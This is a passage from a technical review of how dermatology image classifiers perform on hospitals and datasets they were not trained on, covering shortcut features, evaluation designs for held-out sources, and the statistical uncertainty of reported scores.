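| Vienna, MoleMax | MoleMax HD monitoring system, from 2015 | 3,954 | 24 | 3,720 | 1.2% |

Lighting and colour differ between sources, and people also change them afterwards. Tschandl and colleagues corrected by hand the images that were underexposed or had a yellow or green tint, and left the rest unchanged. Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, measured brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and blur in images of 450 melanomas and 450 moles from each of three datasets: HAM10000, BCN20000 and the collection of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (MSK). These measures differed clearly between the datasets but not much between melanomas and moles, so they are more useful for identifying an image's source than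 for identifying melanoma.

Phone pictures vary in lighting, distance, background, resolution and hardware, as *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* notes for PAD-UFES-20.

Cropping depends on the source too. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the wide MoleMax images to 800 by 600 pixels and centred the lesion where necessary. BCN20000, according to the ISIC Archive, includes lesions too large for the opening of the dermatoscope. Many dermoscopic images also have dark corners or a black circular frame, depending on the lens. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found such corners or frames in 9,187 of the 25,331 training images (36%) of the 2019 ISIC challenge.

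Wegley and colleagues also found ruler marks in 3,445 of the images (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). Doctors use pens to mark lesions and rulers to record their size. According to *CAMEO* (2026), rulers are associated with cancer because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Such counts depend heavily on the annotation. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses an older annotation of the same 25,331 images, which lists only 260 rulers.

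Patients reach the clinics by different routes. The Vienna clinic is a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, while the Queensland practice offers primary care in an area where skin cancer is common. The Vienna clinic photographs its patients' moles every 6 to 12 months, and its MoleMax series consists almost entirely of harmless moles, even though the patients are at high risk.

The disease mix also depends on patients' age and on the part of the body. Chamarthi, Fogelberg and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, give counts of melanomas and moles for three datasets. The shares of melanoma are:

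| Patients and body site | HAM10000 | BCN20000 | MSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30, torso or limbs | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Over 30, head or neck | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| Over 30, palms or soles | 7% | 65% | Too few images |
| 30 or under | 4% | 8% | 8% |

Patients aged 30 or under account for about 10% of these images in HAM10000, 13% in BCN20000 and 18% in MSK. A lesion on the palms or soles is slightly less likely to be a melanoma than one on the torso or limbs in HAM10000, but much more likely in BCN20000. A classifier could therefore learn from HAM10000 that the ridged skin of a palm suggests a mole, and from BCN20000 that it suggests a melanoma.

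Clinical sources that differ in skin tone often differ in disease too. Kunwor et al. (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, describe HAM10000 and the ISIC 2019 data as Western and made up of tumours. SCIN has a wide range of skin tones, but most of its images show diseases other than tumours, so a classifier's lower score on SCIN could come from either difference. Kunwor et al. use DDI to study skin tone separately, because its diagnoses are broadly similar across three bands of skin tone.

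How doctors confirm a diagnosis affects what its label means. In the Queensland series, a doctor removed every mole and a pathologist examined it. In the MoleMax series, most moles were included because they did not change during at least 18 months of monitoring. Both series use the label "nevus", but the Queensland moles probably looked more suspicious.

### Measuring the distance between sources

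Fogelberg and colleagues tried to measure how much such groups of images differ. They took the images of melanomas and moles from HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK and divided each dataset by the patient's age and the site of the lesion. After dropping groups of 200 images or fewer, they had 11 left, which they call domains. Their reference domain was the 4,699 HAM10000 images of lesions on the torso or limbs of patients over 30.

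They compared this domain with each of the others, treating melanomas and moles separately so that a different disease mix would not look like a different appearance. In one comparison, they used a network pretrained on ImageNet to produce an embedding of each image. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, a and b, is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the embeddings are proportional and lower the more they differ. The result depends on the network, so Fogelberg and colleagues also compared pixel values directly, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

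JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

which is zero when P and Q are identical. They drew 250 images at random from each domain, compared them in pairs, and repeated this 30 times.

Both measures separated the HAM10000 domains from those of the other two hospitals, and Barcelona was further away than New York. Differences by age and body site within HAM10000 were less clear, but they also mattered, because domains from the same hospital were not all equally far from the reference.

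Fogelberg and colleagues call the differences between hospitals "technical" and the differences in age and body site "biological". "Technical" is too narrow, since the hospitals also differ in their patients and in how those patients are referred, and the datasets do not record which device took each image. Some domains are also very small, such as the one for palms and soles in HAM10000, which has only 15 melanomas.

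They also trained a network to tell images in the reference domain from images in each of the other domains. It did poorly when both groups came from the reference domain, and better when one group came from Barcelona or New York. They gave this result less weight because duplicates in the ISIC data could have put the same picture in both the training and test sets.

Microscope images provide stronger evidence that networks can recognise a source. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could identify the source institution of skin tissue slides in the AI4SkIN dataset from the outputs of four widely used pathology foundation models. Its accuracy ranged from 97% to 99.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a test needs careful controls. For example, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut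 Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) prepares all its breast X-rays in the same way and balances its three datasets during training, so that neither file handling nor dataset size reveals the source.

### A shortcut that needs only the hospital

Suppose hospital A has images of 400 melanomas and 600 moles, and hospital B has images of 20 melanomas and 980 moles. A rule that labels every image from A a melanoma and every image from B a mole correctly identifies 400 of the 420 melanomas, a sensitivity of 95%, and 980 of the 1,580 moles, a specificity of 62%.

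The AUROC on the pooled images is 0.79. There are 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 pairs of a melanoma and a mole:

- In 392,000 pairs, the melanoma is from A and the mole from B, so the melanoma gets the higher score.
- In 259,600 pairs, both are from the same hospital and get the same score. By convention, a tie counts as half.
- In 12,000 pairs, the melanoma is from B and the mole from A, so the melanoma gets the lower score.

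The AUROC is therefore (392,000 + 129,800)/663,600, or 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. It is also 0.5 at a third hospital if the rule treats all of that hospital's images as A's or all of them as B's. A random split of the pooled images would not reveal this failure, because the test set would contain both hospitals in the same proportions as the training set.

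Real classifiers also use the lesion, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. Because the disease mixes differ, an appearance three times as common among melanomas as among moles means a 67% chance of melanoma at A but only 6% at B. Training rewards a classifier for recognising the hospital and giving these two answers, because each is correct at its own hospital. But if a third hospital's images look like B's and 40% of its lesions are melanomas, the classifier will give 6% where the correct answer is 67%.

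Reporting the AUROC for each hospital separately would expose the simple rule without data from a new source. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) also reports shortcuts in models for breast X-rays, along with evaluation problems that inflated the models' scores.

### The 2019 ISIC challenge

The 2019 ISIC challenge is often cited as evidence that classifiers fail at new hospitals. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes its design and results. The organisers gave participants 25,331 training images in eight categories, mainly from HAM10000 and BCN20000. Sixty-four teams submitted 129 algorithms that used only images, and the organisers scored them on 8,238 test images.

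The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Its AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses, fell less, from 0.981 to 0.907. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.3 points across all algorithms. Diseases absent from training contributed to this drop, but even when they were excluded, the median algorithm's score fell from 68% on HAM10000 to 49% on Barcelona.

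Neither score measures transfer to an unseen hospital, because the organisers had divided the lesions from both sources between training and test, and classifiers had trained on thousands of images from Barcelona. The gap reflects differences in what the two sets of images contain and how difficult they are. When Tschandl and colleagues compiled HAM10000, they excluded lesions without pigment, lesions under nails or on mucous membranes, and blurred images. BCN20000 deliberately includes lesions on nails and mucous membranes, and lesions with little pigment. The 25 best algorithms classified 83% of pigmented moles correctly but only 35% of moles without pigment.

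The gap also varied by disease. These algorithms recognised 70% of the melanomas from Barcelona and 68% of those from Queensland. For benign keratoses, a group of harmless growths, they were right on 42% of the images from Barcelona and on at least 75% in each HAM10000 series that had any.

Combalia and colleagues also say that the test included images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied no training images. This seems to conflict with their statement that the test centres had also contributed training data. They probably meant only the main centres, and the images from the four countries are probably in the HAM10000 part of the test. That part has a series labelled "external", which is not among the four series in the published training set.

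If this is right, the 82.0% score includes the unseen countries and the 58.8% score does not. The top 25 algorithms recognised 75% of melanomas and 92% of moles in the "external" series, compared with 70% and 74% in Barcelona. Combalia and colleagues give no balanced accuracy for the four countries, so the challenge provides little evidence for or against transfer.

The results for the MoleMax series look more like the example of hospital B. The top 25 algorithms classified 99.0% of its moles correctly but misclassified all of its melanomas as moles. Combalia and colleagues attribute this to the mix of melanomas and moles in each source. In HAM10000, MoleMax has 155 moles for every melanoma, so a classifier that recognised the machine could learn to predict "mole".

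There are two reasons for caution. All 25 algorithms gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the test set had very few MoleMax melanomas, perhaps only one. The monitoring programme is also meant to catch melanomas early, when they may look like moles on any camera. Researchers could check this with HAM10000, because the Vienna clinic also photographed some of the MoleMax melanomas with a second camera. If a classifier labelled the same melanoma a mole in the MoleMax image and a melanoma in the other, the lesion could not explain the error.

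### Pen marks, rulers and instruments

In the 2019 challenge, the top 25 algorithms recognised 53% of melanomas in images with pen marks and 71% in images without them. They also mistook marked melanomas for moles more often than unmarked ones. The opposite would be expected if they had learned that doctors mark suspicious lesions. However, the marked and unmarked images showed different lesions, possibly from different clinics, so the marks may not have caused the difference.

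Comparing the same lesion with and without a mark avoids this problem. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) describes a study in which Winkler and colleagues made this comparison for 130 lesions. A commercial network did worse on the marked versions, mainly because it classified more benign lesions as melanomas. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei could not get the network or its training data, so they deliberately produced a similar bias. They removed marked benign lesions from ISIC training images and added many altered copies of marked melanomas. They then did the same with rulers.

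They tested the resulting networks on Winkler and colleagues' 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant. Pen marks lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.902. Rulers, which they added digitally, lowered it from 0.999 to 0.831. The experiment shows how much harm a shortcut can do once a network has learned it, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the training data was deliberately skewed.

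Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, measured the links in less altered data. In random splits of ISIC images, the correlation with melanoma was about 0.15 for rulers and about 0.03 for ink, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. A classifier therefore gains little from using ink as a clue in this data, which may be why the 2019 algorithms did not treat it as a sign of melanoma.

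Bissoto and colleagues then built "trap sets", in which artefacts associated with melanoma in the training images are associated with benign lesions in the test images. In the most extreme version, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in the test, and a network with standard training reached an AUROC of only 0.58. When they replaced the skin around each test lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion, the same kind of network scored above 0.72 without retraining. It had also learned useful features of the lesions, but the artefacts had more influence on its predictions for the original images.

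Training against the artefacts also raised the score on the trap sets. But on data from other sources, it helped only where the images had artefacts similar to those in training, so a classifier trained this way can still rely on other shortcuts.

Instruments are harder to study because most datasets do not record them. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used each image's original size as a proxy, because ISIC had told them that size was a good indicator of the instrument. They trained networks to classify lesions while making the original size difficult to infer from the networks' internal features. If a network had been relying on the instrument, this training should help it classify images from other sources.

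For one network, the AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.857 on clinical photographs from the Asan dataset but stayed at about 0.82 on dermoscopic images from a teaching atlas. Other networks and methods gave mixed results, and some scores fell. This is moderate evidence that the network had used the instrument as a shortcut. Image size may also identify the clinic, so the gain could come from removing information about the patients or the disease mix.

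The more recent *ICON decomposition* extends these experiments by inserting an artificial timestamp or microscope artefact into a chosen share of one class's images in the ISIC 2019 data. The trained models' reliance on the artefact varied with that share. Researchers can use this known shortcut to test their methods for detecting shortcuts.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for visual features that raised the probability of "malignant" in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures. They found that blue and purple skin markings were among these features. To confirm this, they drew dots on generated pictures of plain skin, and the probability rose.

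The effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt also contained example images with diagnoses, the dots still raised the probability on dark skin but no longer did so on light skin. The result of a shortcut test done with one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even on the same model. A related model gave lower probabilities of malignancy for generated pictures of faces and scalps than for plain skin. Both models are small and open, and the method cannot be applied to commercial models whose internal workings are closed.

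### What a held-out source exposes and what it misses

A held-out source exposes a shortcut when the link between the feature and the diagnosis changes there. The rule that recognises hospital A drops to an AUROC of 0.5 at any third hospital. A classifier that had learned from HAM10000 to treat palms and soles as a sign of a mole would do badly on the palm and sole lesions from Barcelona, most of which are melanomas.

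Testing on a new source won't reveal the shortcut if doctors there have the same habit. Suppose doctors at every hospital in a study put a ruler beside 60% of melanomas and 20% of moles. A rule that calls every lesion with a ruler a melanoma has an AUROC of 0.70 at every hospital, so the generalisation gap is zero. The rule would fail at a clinic that measured every lesion, or none. Since doctors in many places measure the lesions that worry them, a classifier that relies on rulers could pass many external tests.

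Chest X-rays have a similar problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. This shortcut can also work at other hospitals, because patients there have drains too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) therefore divides test images from both the original dataset and an external one by diagnosis and by whether a drain is present. It also cites earlier work on COVID-19 which found that testing on external data was not enough to ensure a model was reliable.

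Testing on a held-out source can also miss a shortcut if the feature the classifier relies on is absent from that source. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's deliberately biased networks had AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.999 on unmarked images of the test lesions, which came from a separate collection in Heidelberg. Testing only on those images would not have revealed the bias.

Testing the same lesions with and without a mark reveals the shortcut in both situations, but this works only for features that someone has thought to vary. Images from a new hospital differ in many features at once, including some nobody has listed, so the two kinds of test can reveal different shortcuts.

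## Designs for holding out a source, and how uncertain their results are

Developers can hold out a source in several ways, and their choice determines what the score means. Test sets often contain thousands of images from only a few sources, sometimes only one. The results are therefore much less certain than a reader would expect from the number of images.

### Four designs

The simplest design uses two sources. Developers train, tune and select a model on images from source A, then score it once on images from source B. The score shows whether what the model learned at A works at B, but not whether a model trained at B would work at A, or how either would do at C. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization*, training a network on HAM10000 alone and testing it on six other skin datasets.

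Developers with several sources can pool all but one for training and keep the other for a single final test. This shows how the finished model performs at one hospital, which that hospital needs to know before using it. Other researchers can test their models on the same held-out source and compare scores.

In leave-one-source-out, every source takes a turn as the test:

1. Set one source aside.
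2. Train, tune and select a model on the others.
3. Score the model once on the source set aside.
4. Return that source to the pool, set the next one aside, and start again with a fresh network.

Holding out each of k sources in turn produces k scores from k different models. Together, the scores show how well a training method tends to do on a new source and how much the result varies, rather than how well any single model does. If developers then train a final model on all k sources and release it, that model has no held-out score of its own.

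The last design uses separate hospitals for validation and testing. Developers train several versions of a model on images from some hospitals, choose the one that performs best at another hospital, and test it once at yet another. The test score measures how well a model chosen for its performance at one new hospital performs at a different one.

### Camelyon17-WILDS

The best-known example of separate validation and test hospitals comes from pathology. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten benchmarks for distribution shift. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of small square patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains breast cancer that has spread there. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the number of patches in each part, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives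 the number of slides:

| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-domain validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Out-of-domain validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Their standard network correctly classified 93.2% of the in-domain patches and 70.3% of the patches from the fifth hospital.

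*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* describes a network trained in nearly the same way but selected on the in-domain patches, so neither of the other two hospitals was used in training or selection. It classified 96.6% of patches correctly in-domain, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. A study that tested on only one of these hospitals would have reported a drop of about 18 or 29 percentage points, depending on the hospital.

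The in-domain patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so part of the drop is probably due to new patients and not to a new hospital.

Researchers also use the benchmark's parts in different ways. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) used images from only two of the three training hospitals for training and reported results on the third as "in-distribution". If the model had seen no images from the third hospital, these results were out-of-domain.

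The benchmark is still in use. In *HypCBC*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026) tested a new training method on it and on Fitzpatrick17k, and allowed no access to data from the test source during development.

### Why the test source must not influence the model

Suppose developers train 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70% on a hospital's cases. They test all 20 on the same 100 images from that hospital and report the best score. Each score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points due to chance, so if the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average. In practice the versions tend to fail on the same images, so the best score overestimates accuracy by less.

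A larger test set would reduce this inflation, but if the versions really differ, the developers will still pick the one that best suits this hospital's cameras and patients. Its score will then be an accurate estimate for this hospital but too high for hospitals whose images were not used in the choice. The same applies to every other decision developers make after seeing test scores, such as when to stop training, how to crop the images or which threshold to use.

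Developers therefore have to select models using either in-domain images or a separate validation source. Koh and colleagues found that selecting on a validation source gave test scores at least as high as selecting on in-domain images. They report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on DomainBed, a set of benchmarks with everyday images. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of sources may explain the difference, because DomainBed's datasets tend to have few sources, which can be very unlike each other, such as cartoons and photographs. Skin datasets also have few sources, so results at a single validation hospital may be a poor guide to results at another. A hospital used for validation also can't serve as a second test.

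In leave-one-source-out, developers have to choose the settings again in every round. With six sources, they hold out one, then run a smaller leave-one-source-out among the other five to make that choice. To compare ten settings this way, they train 50 models and then a final one for each held-out source, or 306 in all. Choosing settings on in-domain validation images from the five training sources requires far less training.

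Researchers do not always report which images they used to choose the final version of a model. Li and colleagues split each of their datasets into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, and kept the version that did best "on the validation set". They do not say whether this set included validation images from the held-out source. If it did, the scores are somewhat too high.

### Matching the lists of diagnoses

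Two sources rarely use the same list of diagnoses, so developers have to reconcile the lists before they can score a model. One way is to keep only diagnoses that the sources share. Li and colleagues kept the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 and dropped all other images. This makes the test easier than clinical practice, where some patients have the excluded diseases.

Developers can also merge diagnoses into broader groups. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee reduced HAM10000's seven categories to melanoma and everything else. Merging makes small differences between diagnosis lists irrelevant, but the mix of diseases within "everything else" can still differ between hospitals.

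A third option is to leave the unmatched diseases in the test, as in the 2019 ISIC challenge. This is closer to clinical practice, but the score then mixes failure on a new source with failure on new diseases.

Developers should decide how to match images before they see any scores, and report how many images the matching removed. They also have to decide whether the model may give diagnoses that never occur at the test source. PH2, for example, contains only melanomas and moles. If a seven-class model calls one of its moles a benign keratosis, the answer counts as an error in seven-class accuracy but as correct if the model is scored only on whether the lesion is a melanoma. Limiting the model to the two diagnoses would raise its score, but would also give it information about the source that it would not have in a clinic.

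### The gap, the average and the worst source

Let A₁ to Aₖ be a classifier's scores on k held-out sources. Researchers usually summarise them in one of three ways:

- The generalisation gap is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score on the same metric. For Koh and colleagues' network it is 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 points.
- The average over sources is (A₁ + … + Aₖ)/k, which gives every source the same weight regardless of its size.
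- The worst-source score is the lowest of A₁ to Aₖ.

The gap is easy to misread because its two scores come from different images. If the new hospital's cases are harder, the score will fall even if the model works equally well with that hospital's cameras and patients. Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data. Developers train one model without images from the new hospital. They train a second model on the same number of images, but replace some of them with images from the new hospital. They then test both models on that hospital's remaining images. The difference between the two scores is the part of the drop that training on the new hospital's images can remove.

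This comparison requires enough labelled images from the new hospital for both training and testing. Koh and colleagues did not make it when they measured the 22.9-point gap on Camelyon17-WILDS, so the gap may be partly due to the new hospital's slides being harder to classify.

In a dataset of police stops in New York, models predicting whether a pedestrian had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others. Training models only on those groups or places did not reduce the differences, so distribution shift could not have caused them.

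The average depends on how researchers weight the sources. Li and colleagues' baseline, a network with ordinary training, averages 0.63 over six held-out sources. Weighting by number of images would raise this to 0.73, because more than half the images come from SONIC, where the network did best.

The worst-source score is useful for safety, but it tends to fall as researchers add sources, so it cannot be compared between studies with different numbers of sources. It can also be low by chance if one source has very few images. A new source can still score below it. If five tested sources and a sixth are all random draws from the same population, the sixth has a one in six chance of scoring lowest.

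### More images or more sources

A score at a new hospital can differ from the average over hospitals for two reasons. The hospital itself may be easier or harder than average, and the test images may happen to be easier or harder than the hospital's other cases. If the test has n images and the true accuracy there is p, the variance of the score around the average is roughly

τ² + p(1 − p)/n

where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between hospitals. More images reduce only the second term. To estimate τ, researchers need more hospitals.

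The test set of Camelyon17-WILDS has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides at one hospital, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. For an accuracy of 70.3%, the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±0.3 points, which does not account for the small number of slides or the differences between hospitals. It also leaves out variation between training runs. When Koh and colleagues retrained the network with different random starting points, the accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

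Li and colleagues' results show both kinds of uncertainty for skin images. Their leave-one-source-out test uses seven datasets, but HAM10000 is always in the training set, so only the other six are held out in turn. *Domain Generalization with Small Data* (Chen, Gal and colleagues, 2024) reuses the baseline scores and gives each dataset's size. The numbers of test images below are 30% of those sizes, and the margins are 95% margins for the leave-one-source-out scores.

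| Held-out source | Test images | Accuracy, trained on HAM10000 only | Accuracy, trained on all other sources | Margin from images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 578 | 0.497 | 0.568 | ±0.04 |
| MSK | 1,065 | 0.167 | 0.667 | ±0.03 |
| PH2 | 60 | 0.495 | 0.800 | ±0.10 |
| SONIC | 2,775 | 0.503 | 0.861 | ±0.01 |
| UDA | 180 | 0.495 | 0.626 | ±0.07 |
| Dermofit | 364 | 0.300 | 0.249 | ±0.04 |

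The margins of error are calculated as if every image were independent. This makes them too narrow for Derm7pt, whose 1,926 images must include both a dermoscopic and a clinical picture of many lesions.

Training on several sources raised the score on every source except Dermofit. It also used many more images, so the comparison does not show that the variety of sources caused the improvement. One entry is probably a mistake, because the HAM10000-only score for PH2 is identical to the one for UDA to four decimal places, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 0.4945.

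### A prediction interval for the next source

Suppose researchers have tested on five of these sources, all except Dermofit, and want to predict the score on a sixth. Let m be the mean of the k scores and s their standard deviation. A simple 95% prediction interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 stands for how far the new source may lie from the true mean, and the 1/k for the error in estimating that mean from only k sources. The value of t is large when k is small because a few scores give a poor estimate of s.

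For the leave-one-source-out scores on Derm7pt, MSK, PH2, SONIC and UDA:

- m = (0.568 + 0.667 + 0.800 + 0.861 + 0.626)/5 = 0.70
- s = 0.122
- t = 2.776, with four degrees of freedom
- half-width = 2.776 × 0.122 × √1.2 = 0.37

The interval for the sixth source runs from 0.33 to 1.08. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the results from the other five rule out little except very low accuracy on the sixth. A confidence interval for the mean, m ± t · s/√k, is much narrower, from 0.55 to 0.86. But it describes average accuracy over many sources, and a hospital considering the classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own images.

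More test images would hardly help, because the limited number of images accounts for only about 6% of the variance between the five scores. More sources would help up to a point. With the same s, the half-width would be 0.61 for three sources, 0.29 for ten and 0.26 for twenty. It would never fall below 0.24, because hospitals would still differ even if researchers knew the average exactly.

The score on Dermofit was 0.249, below this wide interval. A correct 95% interval misses one time in twenty, so one miss does not prove that the method failed. Li and colleagues suspect that Dermofit differs more from the training sources than the others do. Leaving out this one difficult dataset would have made the classifier look better and more predictable. With Dermofit included, the mean falls to 0.63 and the interval for a seventh source runs from 0.03 to 1.23, which excludes almost no possible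 score.

The interval depends on several assumptions:

- **The sources resemble a random sample that includes the new one.** Public datasets come from institutions that chose to release their images, and many of these are specialist centres. A rural practice may not belong to the same population.
- **The scores are independent.** Li and colleagues cite the same publication, on the 2017 ISIC challenge, for MSK, SONIC and UDA, so these three may have more in common than three unrelated hospitals. In leave-one-source-out, the models also share most of their training images.
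- **The scores are roughly normally distributed.** An upper limit above 1 shows that this cannot be quite right. Calculating the interval on log odds, ln(A/(1 − A)), and converting back gives 0.26 to 0.95, which still just misses Dermofit.
- **Each source is a single unit.** Yan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*, point out that two well-known datasets of eye photographs each contain images from several cameras. HAM10000 comes from two clinics. Counting cameras, clinics or datasets gives different values of k and s.
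- **The scores measure the same thing.** This is doubtful here.

Li and colleagues report plain accuracy over seven diagnoses, a measure that depends heavily on the mix of diagnoses in the test set. PH2 has 160 moles and 40 melanomas, so a program that labelled every image a mole would score 0.80, the same as the baseline's average score. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the network recognised any of the PH2 melanomas.

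SONIC stands for Study of Nevi in Children. If all its images show moles, the score of 0.861 is the share of moles that the network classified correctly, and a network that always answered "mole" would score 1.00. Without melanomas, an AUROC could not be calculated. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues list the diagnoses in each source.

The five scores therefore vary with disease mix as well as with how well the network transfers. Before calculating such an interval for melanoma detection, researchers should check that every source contains both melanomas and other lesions, and should use a metric such as AUROC or balanced accuracy.

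### One outside hospital: an emergency-department study

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one fixed held-out source in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*. They trained a network on phone pictures from two emergency departments in South Korea to distinguish hives, shingles and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). They then tested it on 100 pictures, each of a different patient, from a third hospital. It classified 96 correctly (95% confidence interval for accuracy 0.90 to 0.99).

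The study avoids several of the errors described above. Lee and colleagues divided the 6,000 development images by patient, selected the final model on 600 of them, and used no images from the third hospital for training or tuning. The model was right on 586 of those 600 images, or 97.7%, so its accuracy dropped by less than two points at the third hospital. This may slightly overstate the drop, because the same 600 images were used to select the model.

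The interval from 0.90 to 0.99 accounts for the choice of patients at the third hospital, but not for the choice of hospital. If Lee and colleagues sampled another 100 patients at the same hospital in the same way, the accuracy would probably be similar. With one held-out source, researchers cannot calculate s, so the prediction formula gives no interval.

The study provides no way to estimate how much accuracy differs between hospitals, so any value is an assumption. If, for illustration, true accuracy varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of five points, the margin for the next hospital would be 1.96 × 0.05 × √2, or about 14 points, ignoring the limited number of patients. The lower limit would then be 0.82 instead of 0.90.

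The third hospital also resembled the first two in ways that other hospitals may not. Hives made up 62% of development patients and 64% of test patients, and the shares of shingles and cellulitis were almost as close. All the test patients were Korean. Lee and colleagues searched the records for patients with one of the three diagnoses and excluded 7 of 107 pictures, for reasons such as poor quality. They also chose which part of each picture the network received. The test included no patients with contact dermatitis or a drug rash, which emergency departments also have to diagnose.

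The task was fairly easy for experienced doctors because the pictures were clear and there were only three possible answers. Without help, emergency specialists were right on 95% to 99% of the same pictures, and physician assistant nurses were right on 73% to 75%.

The results for single diagnoses are less certain. The network recognised 18 of 20 shingles cases (0.90, 95% interval 0.68 to 0.99). In three of its four errors, heat maps showed that the areas with the most influence on the network were mainly outside the lesion, on background skin, a toenail and the edge of the picture, or clothing. This suggests, but does not prove, that the network sometimes relied on the surroundings. Lee and colleagues call the study preliminary and advise against using the model alone for triage.

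### Dropping unfamiliar images: CAMEO

Attia and Mukherjee's *CAMEO* shows how much a result can change when researchers remove difficult images from an outside test. They trained several networks on HAM10000 to recognise melanoma and used an outside test of 100 dermoscopic images of dark skin from the ISIC archive, half of them melanomas. A baseline network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions correctly classified 84.8% of a balanced test set from HAM10000 and 64.0% of the outside images.

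Attia and Mukherjee then measured how familiar each outside image was to this network. They took the network's internal features for an image, a list of numbers x, and subtracted the average features μ of HAM10000 training images. They reconstructed the result from the 64 directions in which the training images vary most, which form the rows of a matrix V, and calculated

R² = 1 − |(x − μ) − VᵀV(x − μ)|² / |x − μ|²

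An R² near 1 means the image varies in much the same ways as the training images. The threshold was set so that 95% of HAM10000 validation images would pass, but only 63 of the 100 outside images did. The baseline's accuracy on those 63 was 81.0%.

The rise from 0.640 to 0.810 was thus in the baseline network's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 0.660 to 0.794 for the network trained with *CAMEO*, which replaces the skin around the lesion during training. Only the test set had changed, so neither network had improved.

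Attia and Mukherjee argue that failures on the other 37 images "cannot fairly be attributed to model quality". Another of their baselines is evidence against this. It trained on 6,998 HAM10000 images in their natural proportions, while the balanced baseline trained on 1,548. The number of correct answers on the dropped images follows by subtraction:

| Network | Correct, all 100 images | Correct, 63 familiar images | Correct, 37 dropped images |
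|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, balanced training set | 64 | 51 | 13 (35%) |
| *CAMEO* method | 66 | 50 | 16 (43%) |
| Baseline, full training set | 82 | 54 | 28 (76%) |

The balanced baseline did worse on the dropped images than the 50% expected by chance. A network trained on more HAM10000 images classified about three quarters of them correctly, so training on HAM10000 alone can be enough to classify many of them. The filter used the balanced baseline's features to identify unfamiliar images, so a filter using another network's features might drop different ones.

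With so few images, the 95% intervals for the baseline's accuracy are wide, about 0.54 to 0.73 on all 100 images and 0.70 to 0.89 on the 63 familiar ones. Attia and Mukherjee excluded images with HAM10000 identifiers but do not name the hospitals that supplied the 100 images. Some could come from Vienna or Queensland, and those would not be from a held-out source. The number of sources is also unknown, so the result cannot be used to calculate a prediction interval for a new hospital.

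A filter like this can be useful if a clinic also applies it and sends the unfamiliar images to a doctor. The result should then include both the share of images the filter kept, 63%, and the network's accuracy on those images, 81%. If the clinic plans to use the network for every patient, the relevant figure is its accuracy on all the images, 64%.

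## What classifiers have scored on sources they were not trained on

Most classifiers do worse on images from a new source than on images from their training sources. Published drops range from almost nothing to large enough that the classifier does no better than guessing, and their size depends heavily on which score the researchers report. In two studies from 2026, accuracy fell by 16.5 points in one and 2 points in the other, but sensitivity to melanoma fell by 27 or 28 points in both.

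### Dermoscopic images

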